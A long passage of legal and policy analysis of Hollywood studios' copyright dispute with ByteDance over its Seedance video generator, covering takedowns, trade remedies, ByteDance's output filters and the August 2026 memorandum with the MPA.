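In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider whether a clip is fair use before sending a takedown notice. That is easy for a near-copy of a film shot and harder for a *Seinfeld* parody. An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the clip after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. But the uploader must consent in the counter-notice to the jurisdiction of a US federal court and agree to accept service of the lawsuit. Someone in Shanghai has good reason not to send one, because jurisdiction and service are otherwise two of the studio's hardest problems.

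Takedowns remove clips but don't affect the model that made them. The platform has to remove the copy that the notice identifies but doesn't have to look for others, and ByteDance doesn't have to do anything about a clip on X. Anyone can enter the same prompt again and post the result from another account. In a letter to ByteDance, two US senators cited a creator who said Seedance had copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents, which is much less than a lawyer charges to prepare a takedown notice.

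ByteDance could claim the same protection for clips that users post on its own services, because section 512 covers material stored at a user's direction. It would struggle to claim that protection for generating the clips, because generation is not storage.

*Cox v. Sony* may have made platforms less eager to comply with takedown notices. Justice Sotomayor objected in a separate opinion that a company needs section 512's protection less if knowing about an infringement no longer makes it contributorily liable. But platforms can still face claims of direct or vicarious infringement, and large ones already have staff and software for handling notices.

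Tom Cruise could not use section 512 to have the rooftop fight video removed, because he doesn't own a copyright in his face. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove images of real people, but only intimate images published without consent. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to platforms about that duty. RCTV (2026), a trade newsletter, noted that the letters did not go to AI video generators or to the third parties offering Seedance.

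Section 512(h) also lets a studio ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify an uploader, without filing a lawsuit first. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce these subpoenas. In 2022 a judge in California quashed a subpoena to Twitter because the posts looked like fair use and their author had an interest in staying anonymous. Even if the platform complies, the studio may get only an email address and the location of a VPN server.

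The account holders' names could still be useful in a case against ByteDance. To show infringement in the United States, a studio would need Americans who made Iron Man clips with Seedance as witnesses. If one of the accounts belonged to a marketer ByteDance had paid, that would support a claim that ByteDance induced infringement. Most takedown notices never become public, so news coverage doesn't reliably show how many the studios sent over Seedance.

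### App stores, cloud hosts and resellers

Apple and Google decide which apps their US stores carry. Both prohibit infringing apps and take complaints from copyright owners, but a complaint does not have the force of a court order, and Apple usually starts by connecting the owner with the developer. In February the stores had little to remove, because ByteDance offered Seedance to users in mainland China, where Google does not run an app store. Once the model was in CapCut, a popular video editor, a store would have had to remove the whole app because of one feature.

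The app stores removed ByteDance's TikTok and CapCut in January 2025, when a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business took effect. Under that law, they risked penalties of up to $5,000 per American user if they kept the apps. If they ignore a letter from Disney, they risk at most a copyright claim, which *Cox* has made weaker.

Cloud hosts were an even less promising target. ByteDance has its own cloud businesses, so a studio had no obvious American host to write to. If ByteDance rented servers in the United States to serve CapCut users, their owner could reply that it only supplied computers.

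American resellers would be much easier to pressure. By May, RCTV was referring to third-party Seedance "endpoints", addresses where another company's software can send a prompt and get back a video. A studio could serve a reseller in California within days, and the court would certainly have jurisdiction. The reseller delivers the clips to its own customers, so the studio could accuse it of direct infringement, much as Ultraman's licensee did with the Guangzhou website that offered another company's model. The reseller would answer that it only passes prompts along, but a small company that offers dozens of models might drop Seedance rather than pay lawyers to test that defence.

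Netflix and Warner had already raised third-party access in their letters to ByteDance. Asking ByteDance made sense because it could cut off every reseller at once, whereas a letter to one reseller might just send its customers to another.

### The senators' letter

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, on 16 March 2026, and Senator Blackburn's office published the letter the next day. The senators demanded that ByteDance shut down Seedance immediately, add meaningful safeguards and "excise unlicensed intellectual property from its data holdings" (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). The last demand was broader than anything an individual studio could ask for, because it covered every owner's works. ByteDance would probably have had to retrain the model for the removal to have much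 effect.

The two senators' letter had no legal force and included no deadline or questions, so ByteDance could ignore it. Blackburn chairs the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which could hold a hearing. Senate committees can also subpoena witnesses, but a subpoena is of little use against an executive who stays in Beijing.

Parts of the letter would have failed in a court complaint. The senators listed the Cruise and Pitt fight among their examples of stolen creative work, although it mainly concerns the actors' likenesses. They also accused ByteDance of introducing Seedance "into American markets", but its authorised users at launch were in mainland China.

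Legislation was the more serious threat, as ByteDance knew from the TikTok law Congress passed in April 2024. Blackburn and Welch alluded to this kind of risk when they wrote that ByteDance had to shut Seedance down if it wanted "sustainable economic ties with democratic, free market economies".

Blackburn later became one of the Senate leads on the DEFEND IP Act, which merges two earlier proposals and was not written for Seedance. It is one of two competing bills, introduced in September 2026, that would let federal courts order internet providers to block foreign pirate sites. Representative Darrell Issa introduced the other, the American Copyright Protection Act, as Van der Sar reported in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*.

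Under either bill, a court could block a site that is primarily designed for infringement, is marketed to promote it, or has little legitimate use. For the last test, the DEFEND IP Act requires "no commercially significant purpose or use" beyond infringement, while Issa's bill would also cover sites where that purpose or use is limited. Seedance probably has enough lawful uses to avoid being blocked under either version of that test, so a studio would have to rely on ByteDance's marketing, as it would in an inducement claim. The NO FAKES Act, the likeness bill that the Judiciary Committee approved in June, would do more about the Cruise clip, but Congress was considering it well before Seedance 2.0 was released.

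### What US trade officials can do

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) runs three of the four main trade tools for intellectual property. Only the Notorious Markets List is designed to name individual businesses, and it carries no penalty.

| Tool | Who decides | Target | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special 301 report | USTR | A country | Diplomatic pressure, and sometimes an investigation |
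| Notorious Markets List | USTR | An online or physical market | Bad publicity |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act | USTR, subject to the President's direction | A foreign government's acts, policies or practices | Tariffs or restrictions on services |
| Section 337 of the Tariff Act | International Trade Commission | Imported articles | A ban at the border |

Each year, USTR's Special 301 report ranks countries that fail to protect American intellectual property adequately. The *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), released on 30 April, kept China on the Priority Watch List, the second most serious category, and under continued monitoring. Only Vietnam was in the most serious category, Priority Foreign Country, and it was the first country there in thirteen years. Vietnam's ranking required USTR to decide within 30 days whether to open a section 301 investigation, but China's did not.

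Seedance probably had nothing to do with China's place on the list. China was already on it in 2025, and the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of trade associations that includes the MPA, asked USTR to keep it there on 28 January, two weeks before the launch. IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026) already raised AI, however, asking that Chinese AI legislation meet standards set by the G7 countries.

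The IIPA could have raised Seedance at USTR's hearing on 18 February, the day Sony wrote to ByteDance. Kevin Rosenbaum represented the IIPA, and the MPA was not on the witness list, according to USTR's *2026 Special 301 Public Hearing* (2026). Each witness had ten minutes, including five for questions, and another week to send written comments.

Piracy Monitor's *USTR 2026 Special 301 report details IPR concerns* quotes a passage on AI from USTR's final report, in which the United States supports voluntary licensing of copyrighted works and AI laws that "ensure copyrights are respected." The studios could cite this position in a negotiation, but it is general and requires nothing of ByteDance.

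USTR's *2025 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy*, published on 3 March 2026, lists ByteDance's Chinese shopping platform, Douyin Mall, where brand owners complained of counterfeit goods, but not Seedance. Seedance is absent because of the timing. USTR asked for submissions in August 2025, and the Motion Picture Association's *MPA's Response to USTR's Request on the 2025 Special 301 Out-of-Cycle Review* (2025) came months before Seedance 2.0.

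USTR makes no finding that a listed market has broken the law, but ByteDance still defended itself. Douyin told USTR that it processed takedown requests in three working days on average and that tens of thousands of rightsholders had registered with its complaints platform. The list therefore gets the company's attention, although brand owners still described little practical cooperation.

The MPA made its next submission in October 2026. Van der Sar's *MPA Takes Credit for Shutting Down Piracy Giants AnimeFLV and Cineby* describes the submission's main targets, including Telegram, the streaming site Kisskh and the pirate television service MagisTV, but doesn't mention ByteDance or Seedance. By then the MPA had signed its memorandum with ByteDance and had little reason to nominate the company.

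The 2026 review was not a natural place for a complaint about AI either, because USTR had chosen to focus on high-quality counterfeits. *U.S. Chamber Comment* (Watts, 2026) also urged USTR to recognise platforms that cooperate with rightsholders. If USTR took that advice, ByteDance could cite the memorandum in its favour.

**Section 301 tariffs.** An interested company can petition the US Trade Representative (USTR) for a section 301 investigation, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to open one. A studio would have to challenge the Chinese government's conduct rather than ByteDance's, most plausibly by arguing that China does not enforce copyright effectively.

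The IIPA's filing would support that argument. The MPA gave China's National Copyright Administration 35 piracy targets for its 2024 and 2025 enforcement campaigns, but saw only a few meaningful actions. The agency usually doesn't act against services that block Chinese users, even when their operators are in China. But Seedance was openly available in China and the studios had not sued ByteDance there, so it would be hard to show that China had denied them a remedy.

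USTR opened a section 301 investigation in October 2025 into whether China had kept its promises in the Phase One trade agreement of January 2020. Those promises include copyright commitments, so a studio could have tried to add its complaint to the investigation. Tariffs would have been poorly targeted, because they apply to Chinese goods and ByteDance mainly sells advertising, software and online shopping services. Section 301 also allows restrictions on services, which would affect ByteDance more directly, but USTR would be using a dispute between governments to punish one company.

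A trade fight could also hurt the studios' business in China, where cinemas took $5.9 billion in 2024. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by announcing that it would admit fewer Hollywood films. The IIPA wants China to admit more and to fully implement a 2012 agreement on film imports.

**Section 337 exclusion orders.** The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can bar imports that infringe a registered US copyright. The complainant must show infringement and an American industry that relies on the copyright, which Disney could do easily. The commission does not need personal jurisdiction over a foreign company to block its products, and it usually finishes an investigation in about a year and a half. This route would work very well against physical goods such as pirated DVDs from China.

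Section 337 of the Tariff Act fails for Seedance because it covers "articles". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company in Pakistan sent digital models of patients' teeth to Texas, where its American affiliate used them to make dental aligners. The commission treated the files as imports. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions, held that articles are material things and that the commission has no power over electronic transmissions. The studios' association had supported the commission in that case.

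Seedance videos reach American phones as data, so customs officers can't stop them as they could a hard drive. Unless Congress amends section 337 or a court abandons *ClearCorrect*, a studio could use the statute only against physical products, such as an imported device with the model installed, and ByteDance has no need to ship one.

### ByteDance's plans for the American market

ByteDance's desire to offer Seedance outside China probably gave the studios more leverage than USTR could. The August memorandum covers models offered through TikTok, its US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). ByteDance would not have needed an agreement about products that Americans use if it had meant to keep Seedance in China.

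The long fight over TikTok's ownership may also have put pressure on ByteDance. Another campaign against one of its products, led by companies with allies in both parties, would have endangered the American businesses it had kept. But ByteDance had resisted the TikTok law for almost two years, so it does not give in to American pressure easily.

The studios also benefited because ByteDance keeps Seedance on its own servers, where it could add a filter. Pressure on one company was therefore enough to change what the official service produced. A developer that has published an open-source model for download cannot add a filter to the copies. Axios' *Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom* cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that Chinese models of this kind went from almost no use in mid-2024 to about a third of all use by the end of 2025.

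How much each kind of pressure mattered is partly guesswork. ByteDance first promised better safeguards a month before the senators wrote, so their letter cannot have prompted that promise. In August it credited "productive engagement with the MPA and its members", in a statement carried by Piracy Monitor. This confirms that the talks mattered, but not whether ByteDance entered them because it feared a lawsuit, Congress or a delayed American launch. A company is unlikely to admit to any of these in a joint announcement.

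### Actors and licences

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has less economic power over ByteDance than over the studios. Its members can strike against a studio that needs them, but ByteDance built a product that works without them. The union could offer famous members and public sympathy. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups, joined it in condemning Seedance.

There is some sign that this worked. ByteDance's promise came two days after the union's statement and covered people's likenesses as well as intellectual property, although the MPA's statement had been about copyright and Disney's letter about its characters. The simplest explanation is that ByteDance was also responding to the actors, whose likenesses appeared in the most famous clip, but it may equally have been responding to press coverage of that clip.

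The studios could also offer ByteDance a licence, which no court could give it. A licence would let Seedance generate Darth Vader legally and let ByteDance advertise that it could. ByteDance would also not need to build filters that recognise every version of a licensed character. Warner's letter had left room for such a deal.

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's Sora for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the licence and the investment fell through. This left the studios without their best example of a developer that had chosen to pay, and removed a competitor that could have offered Disney's characters when Seedance could not.

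A licence from Disney would not have settled the actors' complaint. Disney's deal with OpenAI excluded performers' faces and voices, so a similar agreement with ByteDance could have covered Iron Man's armour but not Robert Downey Jr.'s face.

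## What ByteDance changed and what the August 2026 agreement settled

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 abroad with new filters about six weeks after Disney's letter, without waiting for a licence from the studios. It began offering the model to American subscribers on 7 April 2026 and had been selling it in the United States for four months when it signed the memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the MPA in August.

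### The pause and the American launch

ByteDance had planned a global launch for mid-March, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. Businesses would connect their own software to the model through BytePlus's API, and consumers outside China would get a separate app. On 14 March, The Information reported that ByteDance had suspended the launch because of the copyright disputes, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters repeated the report in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) but could not verify it. Three days later, the Chinese magazine Caixin reported the suspension from its own sources in Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

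The pause was short. The later dates come from CapCut's own announcements, *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) and *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Where CapCut offered or announced it |
|---|---|---|
| By 25 March | Seedance 2.0 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, then more of Africa, South America and the Middle East |
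| 28 March | Seedance 2.0 | More markets, including some in Europe |
| 31 March | Seedance 2.0 | Japan |
| 7 April | Seedance 2.0 | United States |
| 31 July | Seedance 2.5 | Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America |
| 31 July | Seedream 5.0 Pro (images) | The same regions and the United States |

An AFP report carried by Black Belt News Network said in March that the rollout did not include the United States and that it was unclear whether ByteDance had resolved its legal problems. ByteDance did not explain the omission, but it made legal sense because sales in Brazil or Thailand exposed the company to little risk in American courts.

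Some American subscribers got the model later than 7 April. "It might take some time for the model to reach everyone," CapCut warned in a post quoted in No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*. American businesses waited longer, because BytePlus opened its API to companies in more than 100 countries but not the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. Resellers may have given some of these businesses access. One reseller, Higgsfield.ai, charged $0.30 per second of video, or $4.50 for a 15-second clip, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

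ByteDance launched Seedance in the United States three weeks after two senators had written telling it to shut the model down, so their letter apparently did little to deter it. The launch also came 13 days after the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. That ruling may have made an American launch look safer, though nothing public connects the two. The launch made personal jurisdiction much easier for the studios to establish, because ByteDance was now charging Americans for Seedance.

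Seedance 2.5 makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit, and accepts up to 50 references per request. ByteDance was more cautious with this model. CapCut restricted it to subscribers over 16 and left out the United States. In August, CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 for Designer* still listed the same four regions. CapCut did not explain why Americans could use the new image model but not the new video model. Fear of copyright claims is a plausible reason, although an image of Darth Vader can also infringe.

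### How the safeguards work

Suppose a subscriber in Los Angeles asks CapCut for a video of Iron Man fighting a robot. CapCut describes safeguards at five points.

1. It blocks prompts that violate its rules. A list of names is enough to catch "Iron Man", but catching "a billionaire in flying red and gold armour" takes software that can interpret a description.
2. It checks uploaded material. In the first rollout, CapCut also stopped users from making videos out of pictures or footage that contained real faces.
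3. It reviews the finished video before showing it to the user. This check can catch a character that the model produced from a harmless-looking prompt.
4. It marks the video with a visible AI label, an invisible watermark and Content Credentials, a record of the file's origin that other platforms can read. The record follows a technical standard called C2PA.
5. It looks for violations after publication, through its own monitoring and through reports from users and copyright owners.

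BytePlus has similar rules for businesses. Its customers cannot use realistic human faces as source material, but they can choose from more than 10,000 virtual people or get a real person's explicit permission, The Decoder reported.

The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) calls the block on real faces a direct response to the deepfake controversy. But Ruairi Robinson said he had made the most famous deepfake, the Cruise and Pitt clip, from a two-line prompt, so there may have been no uploaded face to block. In that case, only the checks on the prompt or the finished video could have caught it. CapCut also said the block applied to "this initial rollout", and its July announcement did not repeat it. The announcement instead prohibited unauthorised use of a person's likeness, which leaves more room for exceptions than a ban on every real face.

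In a lawsuit, the invisible watermark could prove that Seedance made a clip even after someone had edited and reposted it. But CapCut presents it as a tool for its own use, so a studio would probably need ByteDance's help, or a court order, to read it. Content Credentials are easier for outsiders to check but easier to lose, since a screen recording does not copy them.

The filters could also support a vicarious liability claim against ByteDance, because a company that reviews each video before the user sees it can hardly deny controlling the output.

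### Whether the filters work

No one appears to have published an independent test of these filters with the prompts and results, for Seedance 2.0 or the two models released in July. CapCut says an outside red-teaming partner, hired to look for weaknesses, helped test Seedance 2.0, but it has not named the partner or published the findings.

The Next Web reported on 31 March that creative prompts could still produce "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a real person or a protected figure without quite reproducing them. It attributed this to unnamed industry observers and gave no success rate, so the report is weak evidence of how often the filters fail. Some videos of such characters may also be lawful, because copyright protects a particular character such as Iron Man, not the idea of a hero in a powered flying suit.

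It was also unclear in April whether CapCut's safeguards applied to videos made through third-party APIs, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. A check built into CapCut doesn't cover people who use the model through another company's website. ByteDance can cover them by running the same checks on the servers that generate the videos, but it has not said publicly whether it does so for every reseller.

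The closest thing to an outside assessment of Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro comes from the MPA. In announcing the MOU, it said the two models reflected ByteDance's "continued advances in IP protections". The MPA has good reason to look for failures, and its members know their own characters better than any tester. But it made the announcement jointly with ByteDance and included no results.

A filter that blocked 99.9% of a million monthly requests for protected characters would still let 1,000 videos through. A proper test would need to count those failures on CapCut, BytePlus and at least one reseller. It should also count lawful requests that the filter wrongly refused, such as a request for Sun Wukong, a character anyone may use.

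### The memorandum of 17 August

The MPA and ByteDance signed the MOU on Monday 17 August, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces most of the announcement, which describes a "shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on generative video and image models such as Seedance and Seedream. The announcement names the services TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others".

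Chen took this to mean all of ByteDance's AI models, but the announcement mentions only video and image models, so a chatbot that writes a new *Star Wars* script apparently isn't covered. The announcement also doesn't name BytePlus or the Chinese apps that offered Seedance in February, Doubao and Jimeng. They may be among the "others", and the MPA called the agreement global, so it probably did not mean to exempt the Chinese services. If ByteDance applies the filters in China, the studios have obtained something an American injunction probably could not have given them.

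Including the joint venture is awkward because, although ByteDance can filter any model it supplies, the joint venture controls content moderation on the American app. Neither side said whether the joint venture had signed anything.

Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, said the two sides had worked for several months to put "meaningful guardrails" on the models and would "further fortify" them. John Rogovin, speaking for ByteDance, said that responsible innovation "goes hand in hand with meaningful protections for rightsholders". Rogovin, who had received most of the February letters, admitted no infringement. The new statement did not include the phrase "by users", which ByteDance had used in February to shift the blame.

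### What the two sides did not publish

Knapp noted the same day that the two sides had not readily shared specific details. The missing details include most of what a lawyer would look for first.

| Subject | What the announcement disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A summary and two statements | Outsiders cannot check whether ByteDance complies |
| Binding force | Only the words "memorandum" and "framework" | The MPA may have no claim if ByteDance breaks a promise |
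| Monitoring | Continued cooperation, with no audits or test dates | ByteDance could loosen a filter without anyone noticing at once |
| Penalties | None | A failure may cost ByteDance nothing under the MOU |
| Payment | None | The studios may have received no money for past use |
| Training data | Nothing | ByteDance may still be training on the studios' films |
| Past claims | No release | The studios may still be free to sue |

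To decide whether the agreement is binding, an American court would ask whether the parties intended to be bound and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce, whatever the document is called. A promise to block listed characters within two days of a notice would probably be definite enough, but a promise to keep working together would probably be too vague. Which ByteDance company signed would also matter, and the announcement refers only to "ByteDance".

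A binding contract could have solved problems that copyright law left open by requiring the parties to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private panel decides the case. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which generally requires their courts to enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. The MPA could then have enforced an award in Beijing without a fight over personal jurisdiction or where ByteDance trained the model. Nothing public suggests that the MOU contains such a clause, though a well-advised trade association would have considered asking for one.

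### Claims that may still be open

The studios' claims survived the MOU unless someone released them. The MPA could not give up its members' right to sue without their authority. A release would normally name each studio giving up claims, and the announcement names no studios.

An owner has three years to sue over each infringement, even if it ignored earlier ones for much longer. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the daughter of a *Raging Bull* screenwriter sued MGM over the film 18 years after renewing the copyright. The Supreme Court held that her delay did not bar her from seeking damages for infringements in the three years before she sued.

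If CapCut delivered an infringing Iron Man video to an American on 7 April 2026, Disney could therefore sue over it until April 2029. If CapCut delivered another in December, Disney could sue over that one until December 2029. The studios have time to watch how the filters perform before deciding whether to sue.

The deadline for a training claim is less certain. If, for example, ByteDance copied *Iron Man* in the United States in June 2025, the deadline would be June 2028, counting from the copying. The Ninth Circuit and some other courts count from discovery instead. Disney accused ByteDance of unlicensed training on 13 February 2026, so it would struggle to claim a later discovery, and the deadline would probably be February 2029 at the latest. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages however long ago the infringement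 occurred, but it assumed without deciding that counting from discovery was correct.

If a studio sued, ByteDance could argue equitable estoppel, which can bar a claim if the copyright owner knew of the infringement and led the defendant to believe it would not sue, and the defendant relied on that belief to its detriment. The Supreme Court expressly left this defence available in *Petrella*. ByteDance could say that it spent money on filters and launched new models because the studios had accepted its conduct. Rivkin's praise for the guardrails would help a little, but it falls short of a promise not to sue over training. A written release would protect ByteDance much better. The unpublished text may contain one, and it may also contain an agreement to suspend the three-year period while the two sides cooperate.

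### A success for the studios, or free training for ByteDance

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* calls the deal "a notable win" for the film industry, and World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* describes it as the first of its kind. According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA says on its website that ByteDance took its feedback and added new guardrails.

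There is a fairly strong case that the agreement succeeded on output. Six months after sending their letters, the studios got a public commitment that apparently covers several apps and many countries. By then, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had been suing MiniMax for eleven months and had only got past the motion to dismiss. The May ruling on that motion might have helped persuade ByteDance to sign, though neither side mentioned it.

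The Next Web is more critical of the deal, pointing to what it leaves out and calling it "a truce, not a settlement". A filter that blocks videos of Iron Man does not resolve whether ByteDance copied Disney's films to train the model, or provide Disney with any payment for them. Of the demands in the February letters, the announcement clearly addresses only the one for safeguards.

This criticism is right about the public terms, but the studios may not have given up much. If ByteDance trained in China, their claim over the training was weak in the United States and unsettled in China. Without a release, they also kept whatever claim they had. They may have lost more in bargaining power. ByteDance can now show lawmakers, regulators and business customers a public endorsement from the MPA, so it has less reason to pay for a licence.

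ByteDance describes the MOU as a framework for "continued collaboration" and says it already respected intellectual property and was improving its safeguards. That account is self-serving, but the dates partly support it. ByteDance added filters in March and released the two newer models in July, before it signed anything. The MOU may therefore have required few immediate changes. It will matter more if it stops ByteDance from weakening the filters when a competitor offers users more freedom.

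### Lawsuits by December 2026

No MPA member had publicly sued ByteDance over Seedance, in the United States or elsewhere, by 5 December 2026. The studios were still willing to litigate, since their cases against MiniMax and Midjourney continued.

Ted Entertainment and other YouTube creators have sued ByteDance, accusing it of scraping millions of videos from the site to train its text-to-video products. On 2 October, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. The judge found that the creators had plausibly alleged both that they were harmed and that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) identifies the judge as Jacqueline Scott Corley and the model as MagicVideo, an earlier video generator.

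The ruling is the clearest sign so far that a claim over ByteDance's AI training can survive in an American court, although it is not about Seedance and the creators still have to prove their allegations. Law360 names the defendant as ByteDance Inc., the American subsidiary, so the creators avoided much of the trouble of suing a company in Beijing. A claim over circumvention also depends less on where ByteDance stored its copies. The studios put trailers and film clips on YouTube, so if ByteDance collected millions of videos there, it may well have taken some of theirs. Evidence from the case might help the studios find out, although courts often keep such records confidential.

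### Who is outside the agreement

The actors have no public part in the MOU. In February, SAG-AFTRA said it "stands with the studios" and complained that Seedance made it harder for performers to earn a living, according to Associated Press' *Hollywood groups condemn ByteDance's AI video generator, claiming copyright infringement* (2026). The August announcement mentions intellectual property and creative content, but not voices or faces. CapCut has its own rules on likenesses, but it can change them without asking the union.

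The agreement also does not cover independent producers or studios outside the MPA. Lionsgate, which makes the *John Wick* films, is not one of the association's seven members. A general filter may still protect it, since CapCut says it works directly with copyright owners and takes reports in the app. But a small producer is less likely than Disney to get a quick answer, and the MPA has no duty to act on that producer's behalf.

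Foreign publishers are in much the same position. Within a day of the launch, Japan's government raised the issue of anime characters being used, yet the announcement names no Japanese company or association. Toho, which owns Godzilla, can ask ByteDance for the same protection Iron Man gets, but it would have to negotiate its own agreement or sue.
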